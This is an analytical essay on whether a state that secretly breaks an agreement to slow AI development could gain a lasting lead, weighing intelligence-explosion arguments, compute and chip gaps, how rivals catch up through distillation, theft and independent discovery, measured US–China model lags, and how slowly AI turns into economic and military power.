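The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks slow a process down even when most of it is fast. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think an intelligence explosion could give a state a decisive advantage, but they list Thorstad's paper among what may be the strongest cases against one happening.

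The value of r already includes diminishing returns, so they prevent a sustained software explosion only if they keep r below 1. Even then, a leader might gain a good deal before its research slowed down. Suppose that r is 0.7, p is 0.5, research starts at eight times the old speed, and the ceiling is too far away to matter. Software efficiency would still double seven times in a little over four months, compared with 21 months at the old pace. Research would by then be less than three times as fast as before the jump and still slowing, but the burst could have lasted about as long as the lead in question.

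A shortage of computing power for experiments may be harder to get around. If AI researchers can compensate by designing smaller or better experiments, a larger workforce keeps producing faster progress, but if every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, extra researchers soon have nothing to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour can substitute for computing power in their basic model, but not in a second model that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced systems. Forethought assumes a middle position, in which more labour always helps but helps less and less. The historical data do not yet show which assumption is right, and no laboratory in those years had close to a 900-fold increase in research labour.

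Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds evidence for and against an explosion. Some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software had been improving, and correcting the error makes an explosion look more likely. But much of the measured improvement may have come from a few innovations that work better the more computing power a developer uses. If so, software would not keep improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips.

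A bottleneck in computing power would also change who benefits. A country that automated its research first but had fewer chips could lose its lead to a slower country with more of them. If one party to an agreement to hold back cheated with a hidden fraction of its chips, the other, which had kept its chips in declared sites, might be able to restart on a much larger scale.

Ord objects to the most extreme models, in which capability rises so steeply that it passes every finite level by a certain date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI running on them then does the work of doubling it again. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fit into four years. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but it has encouraged the idea that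 any growth faster than exponential must pass every finite level by some date.

Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality AI improves in rounds, since someone or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next. However much each round achieves, growth can reach a vertical line only if the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this very unlikely. Rewriting the instructions that surround a model can take seconds, but it soon stops producing improvements. Better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

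This makes an infinite explosion less plausible, but it doesn't make a large lead much less plausible. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. At the start, when doubling takes two years, a six-month lead makes the leader 19 per cent faster than its rival. Once doubling takes a month, the same lead makes it 64 times as fast. Ord also notes that an ordinary tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, and that faster AI research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

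The generation time limits what a short lead can achieve. If each new model takes three months to train, a country with a six-month lead can complete only two rounds before its rival begins, however clever its AI researchers are. If each round takes two weeks, it can complete 13. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would also help governments judge how much a few months' head start is worth.

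### Evidence of faster research

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposed studying the real tasks that AI would have to automate and the obstacles to automating them. In September, OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in an accompanying post that the acceleration brings new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

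Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. But even if agents do a large share of the work, the gain in speed may be small. If they could instantly do the work that takes up half of a project's hours, the project would go twice as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, they would have to instantly do the work that takes up nine-tenths of the hours. Wide use of agents is also weak evidence about the gap between rivals, because a rival with similar agents would get a similar benefit.

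Researchers' estimates of the speed-up depend on how the question is asked. Forethought draws on a survey that asked five researchers what would happen if AI took over all AI research. When asked for the overall effect, they expected progress to go between 2 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the sources of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. For a country with a six-month lead, those six months would amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace under the first estimate, or seven years under the second. Both estimates are of the speed of AI progress in general, and a rival would get the same boost once its own AI was good enough.

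The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks the system can complete. Time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. Ord cautions that the test covers a fairly narrow range of computer tasks, none longer than 16 hours, and that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind.

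Ord also shows that growth observed over a limited period cannot establish whether a feedback loop will run away, since that depends on what happens later. METR could check whether a leader was increasing its lead by measuring the time horizons of both sides' best systems over the same months, but a secret project would not submit its systems for testing.

Forecasts have the same limitation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The survey is old for this field, and it covered technology as a whole, so it doesn't show whether two rivals would go through such an acceleration weeks or many months apart.

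Faster progress makes each month of a lead worth more without making the lead last longer. The gap between the countries and how fast the follower copies the leader are better evidence of how long a lead will last than anything measured inside a single company.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Even five years of progress might not give a country power over a rival that also has advanced AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that no single step is decisive than that some level of AI would dominate every weaker system, including the one just below it. They argue that people who favour racing seem to imagine such a level. A country with very advanced AI might dominate a rival that has only today's systems, but not one that is slightly behind. To dominate a rival at level 15, for example, it might need AI at level 30.

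The conclusion depends on how large a level is, which the example leaves undefined. If a level is a year of progress at the old pace, a gap of 15 levels would require a six-month lead and research 30 times faster, which Forethought does not expect without a major change in how AI works. Such a gap might be impossible through software alone if the ceiling is only six years of progress away. But if a level is the difference between two products released four months apart, 15 levels are five years of progress, which a six-month lead would produce if research were ten times faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that being first is not enough, but not that a large enough lead is out of reach.

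Their argument is also weaker for capabilities that work like a threshold. Suppose one generation of AI can design a reliable way to find hidden submarines and the previous generation cannot. The first country with the newer AI then has something its rival lacks, even if the two systems are otherwise almost equal. Its advantage depends on whether it can build and use the device before its rival catches up or finds a countermeasure. The argument is more convincing for broad advantages, such as better planning or faster research, because a rival with AI one step behind could use it to defend itself.

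Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could quickly produce the large gap they have in mind. They reply mainly that such an explosion would also make loss of control more likely.

This reply accepts that the gap might become large enough, but relies on a danger whose size nobody knows. That danger is still a serious problem for a defector, because caution uses up the lead. With a six-month lead and research ten times faster, stopping for two months to test a new system would give up 20 months of progress at the old pace and shrink the gap from five years to a little over three. Stopping for six months would eliminate the gap. A defector whose rival had not yet noticed the breach could test for longer, though every extra month would give inspectors more time to find the project.

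## How quickly do rivals catch up?

How long a defector has to test and then use its AI depends on how soon its rivals can match it. Among models that anyone can buy or download, the best Chinese systems of 2026 were about two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured and how. But those figures describe companies that sell to the public, publish some of their work and lose staff to one another. How quickly rivals could catch up with a secret programme depends on which of their methods would still work against it.

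### How a follower keeps up

Published research is the easiest source to use. A paper that explains a new training method lets its readers skip the experiments that failed. A state can prevent publication by classifying the work, and companies have stopped publishing much of theirs for commercial reasons. Even developers who give their models away withhold part of the method. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Secrecy also slows research at home, because a country's own laboratories read one another's papers.

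An open-weight release gives away the finished model, and the developer can never take it back. A government could forbid such releases, but a US ban would now achieve little against China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months ahead of the best American one. A ban would mostly leave customers with Chinese models, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found are already widely used across the American economy.

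Rivals can also learn from a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher measures, but recent delays in China suggest the same. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

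A company that wants to stop distillation has to block suspicious users without blocking too many honest ones. A secret project has no outside users, so it prevents distillation completely and gives up only the income from selling access. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a rival, because the student has less left to learn from the teacher as it catches up. The follower in Gan's model slows down for the same reason once it has nobody left to copy.

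If a defector keeps its work secret, rivals can try to steal it. A model's weights are a file that can be copied. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Clark notes in *Import AI 465* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a portable hard drive. A thief with the chips to run the model would have its capabilities at once. Stolen methods take longer to become useful, but they also help the thief build the next model. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using a design its spies had stolen from the American programme. Isolated networks, vetted staff and tight limits on access to the weights make theft harder, but they also slow research, which is a problem for a defector that needs to move quickly.

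Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them. This happens constantly among American companies, and California, where most of the leading ones are based, refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements. A government could restrict movement out of a classified project fairly well, but it would have to recruit from a smaller pool, since many researchers at American laboratories come from abroad, a good number of them from China.

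Secrecy laws can't prevent a rival from making the same discovery independently. Laboratories train similar systems on similar data, and some abilities appear without anyone aiming for them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A state can slow independent discovery only by denying its rival chips or by persuading it to stop, and an agreement to hold back persuades the rival only until it notices a breach.

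The cost of any given capability also keeps falling. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model of similar skill released five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices for running the models, and training costs may have fallen much less. American models can be cheap too. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compared V4 Pro with an inexpensive American model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Restricting chips would delay the point at which a follower's smaller supply is enough, but no government can stop costs from falling.

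### The gap in public models

Researchers usually measure a lag by finding the first leading model that did at least as well as a follower's model and counting the time between the two, but they use different tests. Raschka uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on a common scale, and counts from the day a model's weights became public. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, Mozilla uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and UK AISI tests only cyber skills.

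CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

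| Measured by | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | open-weight with closed models, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | open-weight with closed models, length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | average since January 2026 | best open-weight with best closed models | 4 months |
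| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so for now the gap between open and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States. That would change if Chinese companies began to keep their best weights private.

Much of the difference between three months and eight comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI found a lag of eight. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI has not published, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones.

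Developers can train towards a public test, and its questions can leak into training data by accident. Clark, who is not a neutral judge because he co-founded Anthropic, suspected something like this in Kimi K3, which did very well on the standard tests but was brittle in places. A government weighing defection should probably trust the longer catch-up estimates, because the tasks it cares about are not on any public test.

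The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing.

Followers have stayed months behind, but it is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a fall from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5. But Raschka's figures have no clear trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

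In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments are giving up safety rules in the hope of a durable lead over their rivals, and that no such lead is available. Abiri's evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, and CAISI still found a lag of eight months a year later. The argument still holds, since an eight-month lead is also temporary and a poor reason to give up safety permanently. It is most persuasive when a state needs its lead to last for years.

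### Models that rivals have not seen

These comparisons date a capability from its public release, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap stays the same if both sides hold their models back for equally long. But if the leader keeps each model to itself for five months before release and the follower for one, a three-month lag between their products means a seven-month lag between what their own staff can use.

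Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case in which outsiders could see a model that was not on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. A chart of publicly available models would leave it out.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), which would have reached the same level around November. The lead was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more to look for them.

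Part of this lead seemed to disappear within a month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start sooner than expected. OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos so quickly, so it seems to have developed this capability independently.

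However, the institute had tested an early version. A newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in UK AISI's tests, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had finished. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of trend, so the version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners received was still about four months of ordinary progress better.

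Other models closed most of the remaining gap on the 32-step attack over the summer. By August, UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it, with the best two succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. They do not name the four, and some may be Anthropic's own, so the public had an equally capable model on that test after about four months, but a competitor may have taken longer to produce one.

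Kimi K3 completed the attack once in 10 attempts in July, three months after Mythos. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged between 28 and 29. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest models managed to run arbitrary code using 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 using none. Irregular, a security company, was more impressed by Kimi K3's results on a different suite of long attacks. Every model scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 reached the same threshold by the middle of the year. So China took a few months to match the first success but had not yet matched the reliability, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning a real attack.

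The weak results also became part of a dispute about how Moonshot had kept up. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the cyber tests as support for the accusation. Distillation could explain the results, because a distilled model picks up only the abilities that appear in the original model's answers to the questions it was asked. Training mainly for the popular benchmarks could explain them equally well.

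### Chips are harder to copy

Rivals can't download a data centre the way they can download software. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's capacity equals 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will grow to 141,000 in early 2028. Even then, it would have about an eighth of the capacity Colossus 2 has now.

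A single site is a poor measure of a country's computing power, and Chinese companies also use imported chips and rent others abroad. But the gap in production is also large. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

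This advantage depends on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. American policy has lately become more restrictive. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies had been using such data centres to access Nvidia's processors without importing them.

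Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' sources. A model that is two months behind the frontier at release would be eight months behind when its successor arrives six months later, for an average lag of five months. With a year between releases, the lag would peak at 14 months and average eight, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. China's overall lag would vary less, since other Chinese companies release models in between.

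Export controls cost American firms sales and give Chinese firms more reason to develop their own chips and economise on computing power. The Business Times reports that Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the controls, because it lets a developer draw on capabilities that an American company used its own computing power to create.

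That also helps explain how companies with so few chips can be only a few months behind. The leader runs the experiments that fail, and the follower needs only enough computing power to reproduce what worked. The measured lag may therefore be a poor guide to how China would do if it had nothing to copy.

This evidence suggests that, because of its chip shortage, China should expect a shorter lead from breaking an agreement than the United States should, and has more to fear from the other side breaking it. If the United States defected, China would have to catch up with a secretive rival that had more chips, and the lag could grow well beyond eight months. If China defected, the United States could restart with its larger stock of chips and would have much less need to copy anyone.

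### If AI does the research

An intelligence explosion would speed up progress, but it would also lengthen the time rivals need to catch up. Much of today's know-how spreads through people, papers and products. If AI systems did most of the research, new ideas would come from copies running on the laboratory's own chips, and those copies would not move to rival firms or present their work at conferences. The laboratory might also earn more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it, and without access, rivals could not train their own models on its outputs. A rival with fewer chips would also have fewer AI researchers.

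On the other hand, a follower a few months behind would soon have automated researchers of its own, and Clark saw early signs of this research ability in Kimi K3. These researchers could rediscover a rival's methods from small hints and find ways to do more with scarce chips. Followers can already improve faster than leaders. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but they probably won't if part of their speed comes from copying, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

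Automating AI research would make theft far more valuable. Much of human experts' skill lies in habits and judgement that a spy cannot copy, whereas an automated laboratory would have its methods in code and experiment logs, and its model weights would do the work of a research staff. A rival that stole the weights could make up a year's lag in a day, and would then fall behind again only as fast as the leader's extra chips allowed. To keep a long lead, a defector would have to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service from the start, while also hiding the programme from inspectors.

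## Would better AI make a country more powerful, and how soon?

Suppose a defector protects its weights and keeps its rival a year behind. It then has an extraordinary model, but both countries' factories, ministries and armed forces are unchanged. The defector has to put the model to use to gain power from it, and the best-developed argument against a decisive advantage is that this takes a long time.

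The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call electricity and the internet normal too, and they expect AI to change the world as those did, over decades and at a pace set by people and organisations. They also think we should watch power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, almost entirely because of better tools and knowledge rather than differences in biology.

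### From a model to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from turning those methods into products, which they call innovation, and from the spread of those products through society. Early users have to learn what a product is good for, and later whole organisations have to adapt to it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down.

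| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | an AI code editor | trials of whether professionals work better with it | a capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early use | individuals building simple apps | surveys | learning, safety |
| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | economic statistics | firms, laws and norms have to change |

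Benchmarks measure only the first stage, progress in methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. The estimates that put Chinese models two to eight months behind American ones also measure only a lag in methods. A country could be well ahead in methods while its firms and ministries used AI less than its rival's did.

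Turning methods into products is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let cars that drove badly learn on the roads. Tests can also overstate how well a product works. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

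The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how much a country's output depends on it, because they may use it for little of their work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown since.

Adaptation took longest in the electrification of factories, the case Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics. The publisher Tim O'Reilly explains that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one giant motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came decades later, when a new generation gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory floor around the flow of work.

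Faster invention does not by itself shorten any of these delays. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly or AI began to improve itself, since many of the limits lie outside the AI system. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although its drawbacks are obvious. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a state that turned a six-month lead into five years of extra progress would be unable to use most of that progress before its rival caught up.

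### Fast capabilities, slow effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position for a period of much faster progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still expect AI's effects to be slow. They contrast this with the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's fiercest critics. Aschenbrenner's warning about breakout depends on a similar belief.

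AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Results like this can go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

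Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They therefore ask how testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation or different regulators. This weakens the case for slow effects a little, because a government in a hurry to use a lead in AI can try the same reforms. O'Reilly mentions that during the Second World War, the former head of General Motors helped convert American car manufacturing to weapons production within a few years. Peacetime electrification is probably a poor guide to how fast a state would move if it believed its survival was at stake.

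The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects that the effects of AI may be gradual at first and later depart from the pattern of earlier technologies. This is a fair objection, since slow early adoption fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A government that relies on their view to dismiss the possibility of a decisive advantage from AI therefore risks being badly wrong, and it can't reduce that risk by assuming that the truth lies halfway between the two views.

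### What the view implies for races

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other in deploying AI carelessly, because most of the resulting accidents would happen at home. They compare AI with nuclear power, which states did not race to deploy as they had raced to build nuclear weapons. In many countries, local fears about safety held the nuclear power industry back. They add that the American rhetoric about racing China has been about developing models, and that neither country has rushed to adopt AI haphazardly.

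This argument covers only accidents from civilian uses. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics, so citing them against the possibility of a military advantage goes beyond what they claim. They also don't favor an agreement to hold back. They think that limiting who can build powerful AI is impractical and would concentrate control in a few hands, and they prefer to make society better at absorbing shocks.

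Still, if they are right about the civilian economy, an agreement that halts only the training of new models would let both countries spend the halt putting existing models to work, an advantage its supporters seldom mention. A country that secretly trained a successor would then have to take it through the same slow stages, while competing with a rival that had spent the halt getting better at using existing models.

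### The country that uses it best

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that inventing a technology first has seldom decided which country gained most from it. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI raise productivity only after many industries use them, so the countries that gain the most power are those that spread the technology most widely, whoever introduced it.

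Ding's best case is the American overtaking of Britain between about 1870 and 1914. The important inventions of the period included machine tools, which let factories produce interchangeable parts. The United States adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry, though its machinery was not the world's most sophisticated. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Ding attributes this largely to education and standards. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers rather than a small elite. Standard dimensions for screw threads and other components also helped, because manufacturers could buy parts instead of making their own.

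Japan won the leading industries but gained less than expected. O'Reilly recounts from Ding's book that Japan was ahead in semiconductors, consumer electronics and computer hardware in the 1980s, yet did not overtake the United States. O'Reilly's own explanation is that American software spread computing to every other sector.

In all these cases the other country could get hold of the invention. British manufacturers could buy or copy machine tools but used them less. Ding thinks rivals can always get access, because no country monopolised the basic innovations of earlier industrial revolutions. His theory therefore explains which country gains once a technology is available to several. It explains much less about what happens if one country keeps a superior technology to itself for long enough to spread it at home. The differences in training that Ding describes also took effect over decades,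 and they would not have that long if AI spread in two or three years.

Ding expects the United States to be better than China at spreading AI. In 2024 he cited an index of access to information technologies that ranked China 83rd in the world, 67 places below the United States. He also counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

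*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) says China is trying hard to change this. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, science and public services, rather than to build AGI. Chinese companies give away models that developers elsewhere can adapt, and these have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. China is also strong in physical uses of AI. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though Chan notes that American firms still lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots.

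These indicators are hard to compare because Ding's measure the conditions for adoption, while downloads and robots sold measure supply. Neither type shows how much of either country's work AI does, but they do suggest that the two countries may end up ahead in different things. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, forecasts something similar in *The Myth of the AI Race*. He expects "asymmetric bipolarity", in which two leading AI powers have different strengths and neither can dominate.

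If Ding's theory is right, a government has less to gain by defecting to pursue a secret breakthrough. A better model would help a country little if it is bad at spreading technology through its economy. A country that is good at this could gain a great deal from models it is already allowed to use.

### Five routes from AGI to power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) approaches the question from the other end. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank. It assumes that AGI exists or is about to and asks how it might shift power between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms:

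- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- the political effects that follow from the rest.

A defector would hope for the first three and try to avoid the fourth. Political effects could help or hurt. A government that gained a large economic advantage but put millions of its own people out of work might find itself too divided to use that advantage. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects of AGI so that American society holds together.

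AGI would not automatically turn into dominance under any of the five. CNAS says it would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning AGI into dominance could sometimes prove unworkable. For example, a navy might use AGI to plan its shipbuilding, but even perfect plans would add few ships if the yards were short of welders and dry docks. The money might be better spent on missiles that need no AGI.

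The cost of an AI advantage matters because a rival can respond with older tools. If one country spends heavily on AI that finds targets slightly faster, the other may be able to cancel the advantage with cheap decoys. In that case, a large lead in AI gives the first country only a small military lead.

CNAS also considers a period in which only one country has AGI. It advises the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. Both recommendations assume that the country behind would still have time to act. That gives a defector reason to worry, because if its lead in AI turned into power slowly, its rival could attempt sabotage or theft while the advantage was still small.

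### How much a lead can achieve before it ends

Slow adoption postpones the benefits of AI for every country, but does not by itself protect a rival from one that starts earlier. If two countries take equally long to absorb a new AI system, the one that starts a year earlier also finishes a year earlier.

Slow adoption reduces the size of the advantage at any moment. Suppose the benefits of a new system grow steadily to their full size over D years, and a rival gets the same system L years later and adopts it equally fast. The leader's maximum advantage is then L/D of the full benefit, or all of it if L is longer than D.

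| Time to full benefit | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 2 years behind | Rival never catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 years | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off, so the gap would be smaller than shown here at first and larger in the middle, but the last column would be the same. If the rival never gets the technology, slow adoption only delays the leader's full advantage. Evidence that AI spreads slowly is therefore reassuring only if there is also evidence that rivals catch up.

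In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. Their claim applies better to publicly sold models than to a well-guarded project.

A country can also match a rival's AI model more easily than it can deploy one as widely, because running a model in every office and laboratory requires many chips. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China about 15 per cent. If both ran the same model equally efficiently, the United States could run about five times as many copies as China.

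A follower that adopts faster can make up for a late start. Suppose the leader needs ten years to reach the full benefit, and the follower begins a year later but needs only five. After two years, both have a fifth of the benefit. After six years, the follower has all of it and the leader has 60 per cent. This example illustrates Ding's theory, but it depends on the follower getting the technology in the second year.

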